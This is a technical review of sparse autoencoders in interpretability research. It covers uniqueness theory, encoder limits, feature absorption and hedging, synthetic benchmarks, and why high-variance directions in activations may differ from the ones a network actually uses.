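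This argument requires inputs for every possible set of k active directions, and Hillar and Sommer show that k + 1 random inputs for each set are enough. For 3,200 directions with 5 active, that comes to about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ activation vectors, roughly 40 million times as many as O'Neill and colleagues used for GPT-2. That many may not be necessary, and Hillar and Sommer say the number could be reduced.

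An experiment they describe suggests that far less data can be enough. Researchers used a random matrix to compress patches of natural images to half as many numbers, then applied sparse coding to the result. The learned directions looked like noise. But when they compared each element's values with the original patches, the Gabor functions reappeared, so the method had recovered the original images' sparse code despite the compression. This is encouraging for recovering variables from superposition, which is also a kind of compression. However, the experiment only showed a match with an earlier sparse code, and nobody knows whether Gabor functions are the "true" causes of a photograph.

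The theorem is about uniqueness and doesn't give a way to find the answer. It also assumes an exact fit and the right k, and SAEs trained on language models have neither. Nelson and colleagues prove a version that tolerates some reconstruction error. Under this version, two SAEs trained on the same distribution have nearly the same directions and values if the error is low, directions that are active together are close to perpendicular, and the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations and strengths. The condition on perpendicularity is easier to meet than the classical conditions because it only concerns combinations that occur in the data.

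### Why a one-step encoder falls short

An SAE can give the wrong values even when the right ones are unique and its directions are correct. For the three directions 120 degrees apart, suppose a one-step encoder gives the correct strengths whenever one or two features are present. Before the ReLU, the first latent must then be 1 on φ₁ and on φ₁ + φ₂. Since this value is a weighted sum of the activations, it must be 0 on φ₂ and, by the same argument, on φ₃. It is therefore 1 on φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃. But the three directions add up to the zero vector, where every weighted sum is 0, so no such encoder exists. A bias doesn't help if features occur at many strengths, because it shifts weak and strong values by the same amount.

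O'Neill and colleagues prove this in general for layers that have more features than dimensions and where at least two features can occur together. They call the difference between the encoder's codes and the best possible ones the amortisation gap. Amortised inference means learning one function that computes the codes for all inputs, instead of solving for each input's codes separately. TopK and JumpReLU encoders have the same limitation, since they also pass on the values of active latents unchanged.

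The theorem shows only that the encoder must fail on some codes. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier results in which a simple encoder finds the active features with high probability on typical inputs, if its weights start close to the true directions. One can also avoid the problem by using an encoder with several steps, or by keeping the SAE's directions and searching for the feature values separately on each input.

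A stronger encoder may not be better for interpretability. A neuron in the next layer also computes one weighted sum followed by a nonlinearity, so it can't recover the exact feature strengths either. Barin-Pacela and colleagues distinguish between features that a layer stores along directions and features that a later step can read out linearly, which requires many more dimensions. For a million features with 100 active at once, a search needs about 920 dimensions and a linear readout about 20,000, ignoring constant factors. A typical language model layer has around 4,000. If such a layer held that many features, the network could not read out most of them accurately in one step, and an encoder that searched for their exact values might return quantities that the network never uses.

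O'Neill and colleagues think this worry is too restrictive, since a layer's activations already result from many rounds of computation. They trained three methods on GPT-2 and had a language model write an explanation for each of 500 latents per method, then tested whether the explanation predicted when the latent was active. An encoder with an extra hidden layer had a median score of 0.83, against about 0.6 for both an ordinary SAE and a version of sparse coding that searched for each code. More careful inference alone did not give clearer latents, although they think they trained the sparse coding version poorly. Even a high score doesn't establish that GPT-2 uses the latent.

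The encoder may also not be the main problem. In simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, replacing an SAE's encoder with a search over each input did not fix the SAE, because it had learned the wrong directions. Results on language models fit this. *DB-KSVD* finds that a classical dictionary algorithm is competitive with SAEs on six standard metrics. Barin-Pacela and colleagues report that sparse coding beat a TopK SAE on all eight text-classification tasks with the language model Gemma-2-2B, but by only 1.2 percentage points on average. If the one-step encoder were the main limitation, I'd expect methods without it to beat SAEs by more.

 

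### Shrinking, vanishing and unstable features

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, work out exactly what a simplified SAE learns when it has no biases or L1 penalty and its encoder uses the same directions as its decoder. If features in superposition form opposite pairs or regular polygons, the true directions minimise the reconstruction error. The SAE can therefore have a perfect dictionary, but the values it computes for the features are still often wrong.

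In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, the first feature is alone on one neuron, while the second and third lie in opposite directions along another. The true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, but the SAE's values are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature is the strongest, but it looks weaker than the first. They call this feature shrinking. In another example, three features lie 120 degrees apart with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE's values are 0.3, 0 and 0, so two features have vanished.

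No method could recover the true strengths in these examples, so they don't isolate a fault in SAEs. In the first example, the second neuron contains only the difference between two features, which is 0.2. In the second, adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the activations unchanged. A fairer test has two of the three features present at strength 1. A search restricted to non-negative values finds the true strengths, (1, 1, 0), whereas this SAE returns (0.5, 0.5, 0). Cui and colleagues prove that the SAE recovers everything in the limit where features are so rare that two almost never occur together. This is a much stronger condition than the classical theorems require.

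Nelson and colleagues list three obstacles that keep SAEs from benefiting from those theorems. First, most SAEs allow only non-negative values, so a quantity that can be positive or negative needs two latents with opposite directions. This uses up capacity and pushes μ close to 1. Second, the usual training objective doesn't keep the directions far enough apart for the codes to be unique. The codes can be ambiguous even if an SAE learns the same dictionary every time. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* likewise finds that a correct dictionary and perfect reconstruction don't guarantee the right values. The third obstacle is the one-step encoder.

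They address these by allowing negative values, penalising overlap between directions that are likely to be active together, and giving the encoder five steps. Together the changes made training runs agree almost perfectly on one set of synthetic data. On activations from a language model and a vision model, the five-step encoder reduced reconstruction error but made the runs agree less, which Nelson and colleagues attribute to difficulties in training. Agreement between runs is necessary for finding the true features but not sufficient, since every run could make the same mistake.

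### Colour and shape

The objective can also favour the wrong answer. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives a simple case. A layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents could learn blue, red, square and circle, or it could learn one latent for each of the four combinations.

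Suppose the four separate directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and each feature has strength 1 when present. The activation vector for a blue square is then the blue direction plus the square direction. With separate latents, two are active, each with a value of 1, so L0 and the L1 norm are both 2. A joint latent for blue squares, also with a direction of length 1, points along the diagonal between the blue and square directions. The activation vector has length √2, so this latent alone reproduces it with a value of about 1.41, which makes L0 1 and the L1 norm 1.41.

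Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, and the joint one is better on both measures of sparsity, so it scores better whatever the weight of the penalty. Yet pushing the activations along its "blue square" direction changes two variables that the network treats separately. The data are too limited for Hillar and Sommer's theorem to rule out the joint dictionary, because blue never occurs with red and the strengths never vary. If the strengths varied, a joint latent would leave some error. With blue at 1 and square at 0.5, for example, the squared error would be at least 0.125, and the better dictionary would depend on the weight of the penalty.

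Till (2024) argues in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that an SAE with only three latents might use one for a common combination of two features and leave out a rare third feature. He suggests this explains why larger SAEs find separate latents for the word "the" in different branches of mathematics. The network might have one feature for "the" and others for the branch of mathematics, and the SAE combines them.

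This kind of problem occurs in language models. Chanin et al. (2024), in *A Is for Absorption*, tested latents that seemed to detect a word's first letter and found that they failed to activate on some words starting with that letter. If a latent for a particular word also includes the direction for its first letter, the letter's latent can stay off, which saves one active latent. Changing the size or sparsity of the SAE did not solve the problem.

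Sparsity doesn't always favour combinations, however. Suppose there are nine colours and nine shapes, with three of each present on a typical input. Separate latents for colours and shapes would require 3 + 3 = 6 active latents, compared with 3 × 3 = 9 if every pair present had its own latent. The separate dictionary is also smaller, with 18 latents instead of 81. On this count, a well-tuned SAE should learn colours and shapes separately.

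The count assumes that every pair's latent is active. If the activation vector is the sum of three colour directions and three shape directions, a search could match each colour with one shape and use only three joint latents, with an L1 norm of 4.24 instead of 6 for the separate code. A one-step encoder that treats all pairs alike can't produce this matching, because all nine latents receive the same value, so the encoder's weakness may help here. Even where the separate code is sparser, the network might use the combinations.

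### The assumption that activations are sparse sums

Every guarantee in this section assumes that activations are sums of a fixed set of directions, with few active at a time. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect the sums. It draws on results that networks trained for classification recover the underlying features of their data up to a linear transformation, which sparse coding could then undo. The linear transformation doesn't imply that few features are active at a time, which depends on the data and on what counts as a feature.

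Different SAEs also make different assumptions about how the activations are arranged, as *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues, so they may find different concepts in the same layer. For example, a ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so no single ReLU latent can be active only on the middle section of a line.

The assumption fails when a layer stores a continuous quantity along a curve. The Apollo Research post gives the example of a curve in ten dimensions and an SAE with 500 latents, each active on one short segment. The network might instead use 100 directions that divide the curve more finely where its later steps need precision. The post reports that SAEs trained on the input to GPT-2 Small's first layer learn latents like these for a token's position in the text. Such an SAE has low reconstruction error and few active latents even though no sparse sum generated the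 data, so a good sparse fit is weak evidence that the assumption holds.

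## Do sparse autoencoders find the right features when the features are known?

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE's latents against, so researchers also test SAEs on synthetic data. They choose a set of directions and make each activation vector by adding up a few of them at random strengths. They then train an SAE on the vectors alone and compare its dictionary with the original directions. These activations are sparse sums by construction, so if the SAE fails to recover the directions, the cause can't be that the activations lack that structure.

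### The first tests

An early test, from 2022, used 512 random directions in 256 dimensions as the true features. About 5 were active at a time, with strengths between 0 and 1, and some were active more often than others. To score an SAE, the researchers found the highest cosine similarity between each true direction and any latent's direction, then averaged these maxima. This score, the mean max cosine similarity, is 1 if every feature has a latent that points in exactly the same direction.

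An ordinary SAE with an L1 penalty scored close to 1 over a wide range of penalties. This surprised the researchers, who had thought an SAE might well reconstruct the data with the wrong directions. The SAE also worked when its dictionary was up to eight times larger than the set of true features. When the penalty was too weak, the SAE reconstructed the data well but recovered the features poorly.

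The conditions in this test were favourable. It used 256 dimensions, and by the typical-case formula from compressed sensing, a search needs about 46 to find the right code when 5 of 512 features are active.

The score is also lenient because several features can be matched to the same latent. In the earlier example where PCA returned the sum and difference of two variables, the sum has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with both true directions, so PCA would score 0.89. If each feature must be matched to a different component, one is matched to the difference, with a similarity of 0.45 (ignoring signs), and the average drops to 0.67. Some later tests use this stricter one-to-one matching.

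### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, object that the earlier tests had only about two features per dimension, whereas SAEs for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension. They used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of directions and the average number active.

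When all features were equally frequent, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on the number of active latents for every input, which leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. TopK's advantage is a little surprising, since the true number of active features varied from one input to the next, and BatchTopK, unlike TopK, can vary its number of active latents to match.

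In the second test, a few features were common and most were rare, as seems true in language models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%. The first version of the paper gave a single headline figure of 9%, which does not reflect TopK's higher recovery.

The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent ones, so these percentages understate how much of the activity the SAEs accounted for. Feature frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 inputs to 1 in 300,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. An SAE that recovered exactly the most frequent 8% of features would cover about 55% of the times a feature was active, and one that recovered the most frequent 43% would cover about 99%. That may be enough for some purposes, but the missing features would matter to someone looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour.

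The test is also very hard. By the same formula as before, a search would need about 200 dimensions to find the right codes, and here there are 100. The task is even harder for a one-step encoder, because the latent for an absent feature still picks up overlaps with the 20 features that are present. In 100 dimensions, these overlaps produce a false reading with a typical size of √(20/100), or about 0.45, compared with about 1 for a feature that is present. With 3,180 absent features, about 40 false readings will exceed 1 by chance. If the encoder reads along the true directions, only about 7 of the 20 largest readings will belong to features that are present. So even with a nearly perfect dictionary, most of the TopK SAE's active latents probably corresponded to absent features.

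### Absorption, and the difference between directions and activation patterns

Korznikov and colleagues made their features independent of one another. Real features depend on each other, and this dependence causes some of the best-understood errors of SAEs.

Feature absorption can occur when one feature implies another. Chanin et al. found it in latents for the first letter of a word. Suppose a layer has perpendicular directions for "dog" and "golden retriever", and every golden retriever activates both at strength 1. An SAE can represent golden retrievers with one active latent instead of two if its "golden retriever" latent points along the diagonal between the two directions and its "dog" latent stays off. A one-step encoder can keep the "dog" latent off for golden retrievers by giving it a negative weight on the "golden retriever" direction.

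The "dog" latent then has exactly the right direction but is inactive on every golden retriever. The "golden retriever" latent is active on exactly the right inputs, but its cosine similarity with the true direction is only 0.71, and pushing the activations along it also adds "dog".

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* (2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, shows that neither kind of recovery implies the other in general. They coincide only under special conditions, for instance when a single feature dominates the events that activate a latent. It also argues that better training would not remove several of the known errors, because the objective rewards them even with unlimited data. Some of these errors depend on the order in which an SAE learns features, because once one latent has accounted for part of the activations, a different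 direction becomes the best choice for the next. This could explain why different training runs produce different dictionaries.

The distinction matters in practice. A researcher who wants to change a model's behaviour by adding a direction needs the direction to be right, while one who wants to detect when a model is representing a concept such as weapons needs the latent to be active on the right inputs.

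To measure absorption in real SAEs, Chanin et al. first had to rule out feature splitting, in which two or more latents together represent one feature. They trained a classifier to detect a word's first letter from one latent, then from two, and so on, and counted a split whenever adding a latent raised the score by more than a set threshold. A second latent helped a lot for words starting with L but made little difference for N. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, absorption was more common in SAEs that were wider or sparser, even though widening the dictionary is the natural way to find more features.

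### Hedging and the wrong L0

Optimising for sparsity causes absorption, but optimising for reconstruction can also distort features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) finds that an SAE with fewer latents than there are features merges correlated features.

An example with a single latent shows why. Suppose a layer stores features A and B along perpendicular directions, both with strength 1 when present. B occurs only together with A, on half of the inputs that contain A. If the latent points along A, it leaves out B, which gives a squared error of 1 on half of these inputs, or 0.5 on average. If it tilts about 32 degrees towards B, the average error falls to 0.19, even though the latent then adds some of B when B is absent.

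Chanin and colleagues think SAEs for language models almost certainly have fewer latents than there are features, and that many of these features are correlated. They suspect hedging is one of the main reasons SAEs do worse than classifiers trained with labels. Hedging is more severe in narrower SAEs, which is a concern for Matryoshka SAEs because their smallest group of latents has to reconstruct the activations on its own.

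A dictionary with enough latents can have a similar problem if too few of them are allowed to be active at once. In the example with A and B, the dictionary might have two latents, only one of which can be active at a time. If the latents point along A and B, the SAE has to leave out one feature whenever both are present, which gives a squared error of 1. If the second latent points along the diagonal instead, the error is zero on every input. A researcher who compares the two dictionaries' reconstruction error at the same L0 would therefore choose the wrong one.

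*Sparse but Wrong* shows that an SAE can mix features when its L0, the average number of active latents, doesn't match the true number of active features. In synthetic data with 11 features active on average, an SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features exactly. With an L0 of 5, mixing affected every latent, especially those for frequent features. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features but many were still correct. In a smaller example with a true L0 of 2, setting the SAE's L0 to 1.8 was enough to cause mixing. When two features tended not to occur together, the latent for one contained a negative amount of the other.

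This suggests that an L0 that is too high is safer than one that is too low. But nobody knows the true L0 for a language model, and it can't be determined from reconstruction error, just as the right number of components in NMF couldn't be.

### Pairs that look like single features

The example with colours and shapes showed that the L1 penalty can favour a latent for "blue square" over separate latents for "blue" and "square". A small 2024 experiment tested whether SAEs learn such combinations in practice. It had two pairs of features, and each input contained one feature from each pair. The researchers first trained a small network to store all four features in two dimensions. The network placed one pair along the horizontal axis and the other along the vertical, with the members of each pair in opposite directions. The researchers then trained SAEs on the network's activations.

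The SAEs mostly learned the diagonals, which correspond to combinations. When the two strengths on an input were always equal, this was hardly a mistake, because every activation vector lay on a diagonal and the data contained no evidence that the axes were the "true" directions.

When the two strengths varied independently, so that the activation vectors filled a square, the SAEs learned the diagonals even more cleanly. The axes and the diagonals can each reconstruct every point in the square exactly, but the average L1 norm is 1 with the axes and 0.94 with the diagonals. The penalty is therefore still slightly lower for the diagonal combinations.

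In a third version, 75% of the inputs contained only one feature. The axes now give a lower average L1 norm than the diagonals, 0.63 compared with 0.77. The SAEs found the true features more often, but still not reliably. This suggests that training sometimes misses the true features even when they give a lower loss. The problem may be less severe in larger networks, because with only two dimensions an SAE has few ways to move away from a bad solution during training.

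The experiment also tested a penalty on latents with similar directions, which *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* had proposed as a remedy. It didn't help, and couldn't have in this setting, because the four diagonals are just the four true directions rotated by 45 degrees. The similarities within each set are identical, so the penalty is the same for both.

### A larger test with correlation and hierarchy

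Researchers found most of these errors in data sets made to produce them. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) combines the conditions from those data sets in one larger benchmark. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and on average 34 are active. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees like the one with "dog" and "golden retriever". A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, and two children of the same parent can't be active together. The benchmark also includes weaker correlations across all features.

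Unlike the test with 3,200 features, this one has enough dimensions for the right codes. The typical-case formula gives a minimum of about 420, well below the 768 available. However, the recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, a quarter as many as there are features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they assume language models also have more features than any SAE has latents.

They matched each latent to the true feature with the most similar direction and tested how well the latent detected it. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent is active) with recall (how often the latent is active when the feature is present), and is 1 for a perfect detector. The best SAE reached about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with labels on the same activations averaged 0.974, so a linear classifier could recover most of the information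 that the SAE latents missed.

The comparison somewhat favours the classifiers. Each had a threshold tuned for its own feature, while a latent counted as active whenever its value was above zero. The classifiers were also tested on the 4,096 most frequent features, which need not be the ones the SAEs learned. Still, an SAE is supposed to find features without labels, and 0.88 means a typical latent makes a fair number of mistakes even under conditions that suit the method. Raising L0 doesn't fix this, because it improves recall but worsens precision.

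The benchmark also shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without recovering the features. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents but poor reconstruction, and the reverse was true of matching pursuit SAEs. A matching pursuit SAE picks the latent that best matches the activation vector, subtracts its contribution, and repeats with what is left. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well, apparently because it used accidental overlaps between directions to improve the fit. This is evidence that replacing the one-step encoder with a more powerful one would not be enough to recover the features.

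When the strength of each feature varied more, every autoencoder design found more accurate directions but was worse at detecting when features were present. Very strong activations make a direction easier to locate, but weak ones are hard to distinguish from interference.

Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark and got very different results. Similarity in the table is the lenient score from the 2022 test, on which random directions would get roughly 0.15.

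| Design | Explained variance at L0 20 | Similarity at L0 20 | Explained variance at L0 100 | Similarity at L0 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

Matryoshka ranks last here, but it ranked first in the tests by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who didn't include plain TopK. The two groups used different scores and training settings. Korznikov and colleagues kept the settings from their own synthetic test, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso modified the Matryoshka objective to revive latents that had stopped being active, and found that this helped a lot at low L0. Neither ranking alone is a good basis for choosing a design. All four designs did better with an L0 of 100 than with 20. The true value is 34, so this fits the finding that setting L0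 too low is worse than setting it too high.

### Board games and compiled programs

Synthetic activations come from a formula, and no later layer uses them. Researchers can therefore use them to test whether an SAE finds the features that generated the data, but not whether it finds the variables a network uses. Researchers need a network whose computation they at least partly know to test the latter.

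The moves played so far in a board game determine the position on the board, so tracking the position should help a network predict the next move from the earlier ones. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues tested SAEs on networks trained to make such predictions in chess and Othello. They checked whether SAE latents detected facts such as "there is a knight on F3", and whether the whole board could be reconstructed from the latents. The SAEs captured much of the position, but less than classifiers trained with labels.

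These tests are more realistic than synthetic data because training, not the experimenter, determines how the network stores the position. But this also makes it less certain which variables the SAE should find. Suppose a network records whether a piece belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is white. A latent that tracks this perfectly would score poorly as a detector of white pieces, since it would be active on them only when it is White's turn. The low score would reflect the researcher's choice of variable, not a fault in the SAE. A high score can also mislead, because a latent can track a fact about the board that later layers don't use.

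Compiled transformers remove this uncertainty. Tracr, for example, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used for language models, so every variable in the program is a known variable in the network. But the compiler normally gives each variable its own dimensions, so the network has no superposition, the problem SAEs are meant to solve. InterpBench is a collection of partly synthetic transformers with known circuits, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider it not directly applicable to SAEs because it is meant for testing circuit-finding methods. A network known to compute with features in superposition would be a more useful test.

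### Do the results carry over to real activations?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE that fails on synthetic data, where activations really are sparse sums of features, is unlikely to work on a language model. Korznikov and colleagues similarly say that a more realistic version of their test would be harder.

This is probably right about correlations, but not about overlap. In the test with 3,200 features, a typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.36 with its nearest neighbour, compared with about 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that this overlap depends mainly on the number of dimensions and only weakly on the number of features. They estimate that even a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, would overlap only about as much as those in SynthSAEBench. So although 32 features per dimension is a realistic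 ratio, features in a 100-dimensional test overlap much more than they are likely to in a language model. A trained network might also do better than random directions, for example by keeping features that often occur together close to perpendicular.

SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns seen in language models, which is the best evidence that synthetic results carry over. For example, Matryoshka SAEs learn good latents but reconstruct poorly, matching pursuit does the opposite, and classifiers trained on labels outperform SAEs. JumpReLU and BatchTopK also perform about equally well in both settings, although this is weaker evidence because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned JumpReLU for the synthetic data. They conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs, not the assumption that features are directions. The first part of this conclusion is well supported. But the synthetic data satisfies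 the assumption by construction, so the test can't show that the assumption also holds in language models, where the SAEs may be inadequate and the assumption may also be false.

There were also early signs of a mismatch between synthetic data and real activations. In the 2022 synthetic tests, two dictionaries of different sizes resembled each other closely when both had found the true features. But when the researchers trained SAEs on a small language model's activations, the average similarity between dictionaries never exceeded about 0.4. They couldn't tell whether their SAEs were undertrained, the activations were noisy, or the synthetic data had been too simple.

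It is unclear whether TopK's advantage on synthetic data extends to real networks. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues found that fully trained TopK SAEs, like the other designs, scored little better on standard metrics than versions with some parts frozen at random values. They take this to mean that TopK's success was an artefact of the synthetic setup. But they also argue that these metrics can't establish whether an SAE has found the true features. If so, TopK might still recover more of Gemma's features than the other designs do, without the metrics showing it.

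## Why can the main structure in activations differ from what the network uses?

In the example with a and b, the next layer didn't read the direction with the most variance, but that layer was invented for illustration. To find out whether training produces the same mismatch, researchers have trained networks on tasks where they know what the network has to compute.

### An easy feature and a hard one

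Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network with 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, to give two answers. The easy answer was the value of one input, and the hard answer was whether the sum of four others was odd. Flipping any of those four changes the hard answer, so no single input gives any information about it. The other 27 inputs were irrelevant.

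The trained network gave both answers perfectly on new inputs. The output layer computes each answer as one weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, so the two answers have the same role in that layer. To measure how strongly the layer represents each answer, the researchers predicted every neuron's activation from that answer alone and calculated the share of variance explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on what the result means for neuroscience, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%.

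The output can be equally good for both features because the output layer's weights can compensate for the difference in variance. If each feature lay along a single direction, ten times the variance would mean about 3.2 times the strength, and a weight 3.2 times as large on the hard feature would cancel this. Lampinen and colleagues tested the effect of each feature by taking the difference between the layer's typical activations with the feature present and absent, and adding multiples of it to the layer. Consistent with this explanation, they could flip the network's answer for that feature on every input without changing the other answer, and smaller additions were enough for the hard feature. So the network uses both features, and its output is if anything more sensitive to the hard one.

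### Learning order and the many ways to compute a hard feature

The network learns the easy feature first, and features learned first tend to account for more of the variance in the activations. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still accounted for more variance.

The rest of the gap has to do with how a network can compute a nonlinear feature. All the natural ways to represent a linear feature are the same up to a linear transformation, but this isn't true of nonlinear features. For example, XOR is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One network could compute it with a neuron for "at least one" and a neuron for "not both", and another with neurons for "only the first" and "only the second".

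| Inputs | At least one | Not both | Only the first | Only the second | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both networks, the next layer computes XOR by adding the two neurons' activations (and subtracting 1 in the first network). But the first network has identical activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0), while the second has identical activations for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each network distinguishes a pair of inputs that the other doesn't, so no transformation turns either network's activations into the other's.

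If the four inputs are equally common, XOR explains only a third of the variance in either network, although it is all that either network computes. The other two-thirds lie along the difference between the two neurons, which is uncorrelated with XOR. PCA would therefore return this difference as its first component, even though it has no effect on the output.

To allow for this, Lampinen and colleagues also predicted the activations from all 16 possible patterns of the four relevant inputs, which captures any way of computing the hard feature from those inputs. A large gap remained when the network had learned both features together, but it disappeared when the network had learned the hard feature first, and in some of those cases the hard feature was slightly ahead. So the two causes together seem to account for the imbalance in this network.

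This doesn't give researchers a way to correct for the imbalance elsewhere, because the test required retraining the network and knowing in advance what it computes. Other things also affect how much variance a feature explains. Features present in 10% of the training data explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, and transformers gave more variance to the answers they had to output first. The easier feature wasn't always favoured, either. One type of image network, the ResNet, represented shape more strongly than colour in some tasks, although colour was easier to learn. Small networks trained with the common algorithm Adam and moderate dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) slightly favoured the hard feature. The variance a feature explains therefore depends on a mix of factors, many of which have little to do with how the network uses the feature.

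### What squared error leaves out

This affects PCA most directly. In the two-feature network, a plot of the first two components shows two neat clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, so a researcher could easily conclude that the network computes nothing else. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only these two components, the network still computed the easy feature perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the hard feature until they kept at least four. In networks trained on more easy features, the hard feature appeared in even later components.

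Lampinen and colleagues didn't train any SAEs, but they expect them to have a similar bias because SAEs also minimise squared error. An SAE that reproduced everything in the last hidden layer except the hard feature would still explain 95% of the variance. An L1 penalty makes this worse, because the shrinkage described earlier subtracts the same amount, λ/2, from every value and so removes the weakest features altogether. With λ = 0.2, a feature with a strength of 0.09 on its own direction is always absent from the code, even though the next layer could multiply it by 100.

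In language models, a single direction can dominate the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component holds between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. Massive activations cause this. They are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few positions in the text, and they help to control attention but can be nearly the same whatever the text is about. An SAE that reproduces this one direction almost exactly can score very well on explained variance even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the first component.

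Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, projected GPT-2's activations in several layers onto the eight directions with the most variance, which kept about 95% of it. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256 of the 768 dimensions, and 99.9% of the variance, still gave a perplexity of 145. Salfati, who works at a compression company and tested on only 16 samples of text, concludes that the high-variance directions are not the important ones. But the test shows only that the discarded directions matter a lot in combination. It doesn't show that the model could do without the ones Salfati kept. And if one direction accounts for most of the variance, keeping 95% may preserve very little of what distinguishes one text from another.

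There is better evidence that a high-variance direction can be useless at most positions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a 2024 case involving the direction with the most variance at one point in a network. At every position after the first, researchers could replace this direction's value with the value from another input without any functional effect. The review adds that an ordinary dictionary used 593 latents for this direction, compared with two for a dictionary trained end to end to preserve the network's output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues proposed this kind of training in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) because they worried that ordinary SAEs learn more about the structure of the data set than about the network's computation.

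Variance still gives some information about which directions a network uses. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, looked for the direction that Llama-2-7B uses for a person's year of birth. They predicted the year from the activations with two linear regressions, one ordinary and one with a penalty on large weights. The ordinary regression predicted the year more accurately. But when they replaced the activations' value along its direction with the value from another person, the model's answers were no closer to that person's decade than without the replacement. Doing the same along the penalised regression's direction roughly halved the error. This direction was close to the best one they found by searching with interventions, and the activations varied far more along both of these than along the ordinary regression's direction. The results in a small transformer were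 similar.

Ordinary regression gives each principal component a weight equal to its covariance with the target divided by its variance, so a direction with tiny variance can get a huge weight from a slight, accidental covariance. Among directions that correlate with a quantity, those with higher variance are therefore probably better candidates. Lampinen and colleagues also warn against ignoring variance, because all but two dimensions of the last hidden layer in their two-feature network must be irrelevant to its outputs. Variance is a reasonable guide to which directions to examine first, but it doesn't rank them by importance.

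### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

If PCA drops low-variance features that the network needs only occasionally, a network simplified this way should work on familiar inputs and fail on others. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on transformers trained to close brackets. The training data had 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. To choose a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

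Its second attention head does this by comparing vectors called queries and keys, one of each for every position. Friedman and colleagues collected these vectors from 1,000 training sequences and projected them onto their main directions, using a close relative of PCA. On new sequences with familiar arrangements of brackets, four dimensions were enough for the simplified network to match the original's predictions almost 100% of the time. On unfamiliar arrangements, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. Replacing each vector with the nearest of a few cluster centres had the same problem.

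The main directions seem to have captured coarse facts, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, which are usually enough on familiar data. With eight dimensions, the simplified network made similar errors to the original at shallow depths, but it failed in some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right. A researcher who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated what the original could do.

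A simplification can also misrepresent a network by performing better than it does. Friedman and colleagues replaced the head's attention, normally spread over several positions, with attention to only the highest-scoring one. This simplification doesn't depend on any data, and it matched the original well on unfamiliar arrangements, but it did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting. It implemented the clean algorithm a person would write down, which the original network didn't follow exactly.

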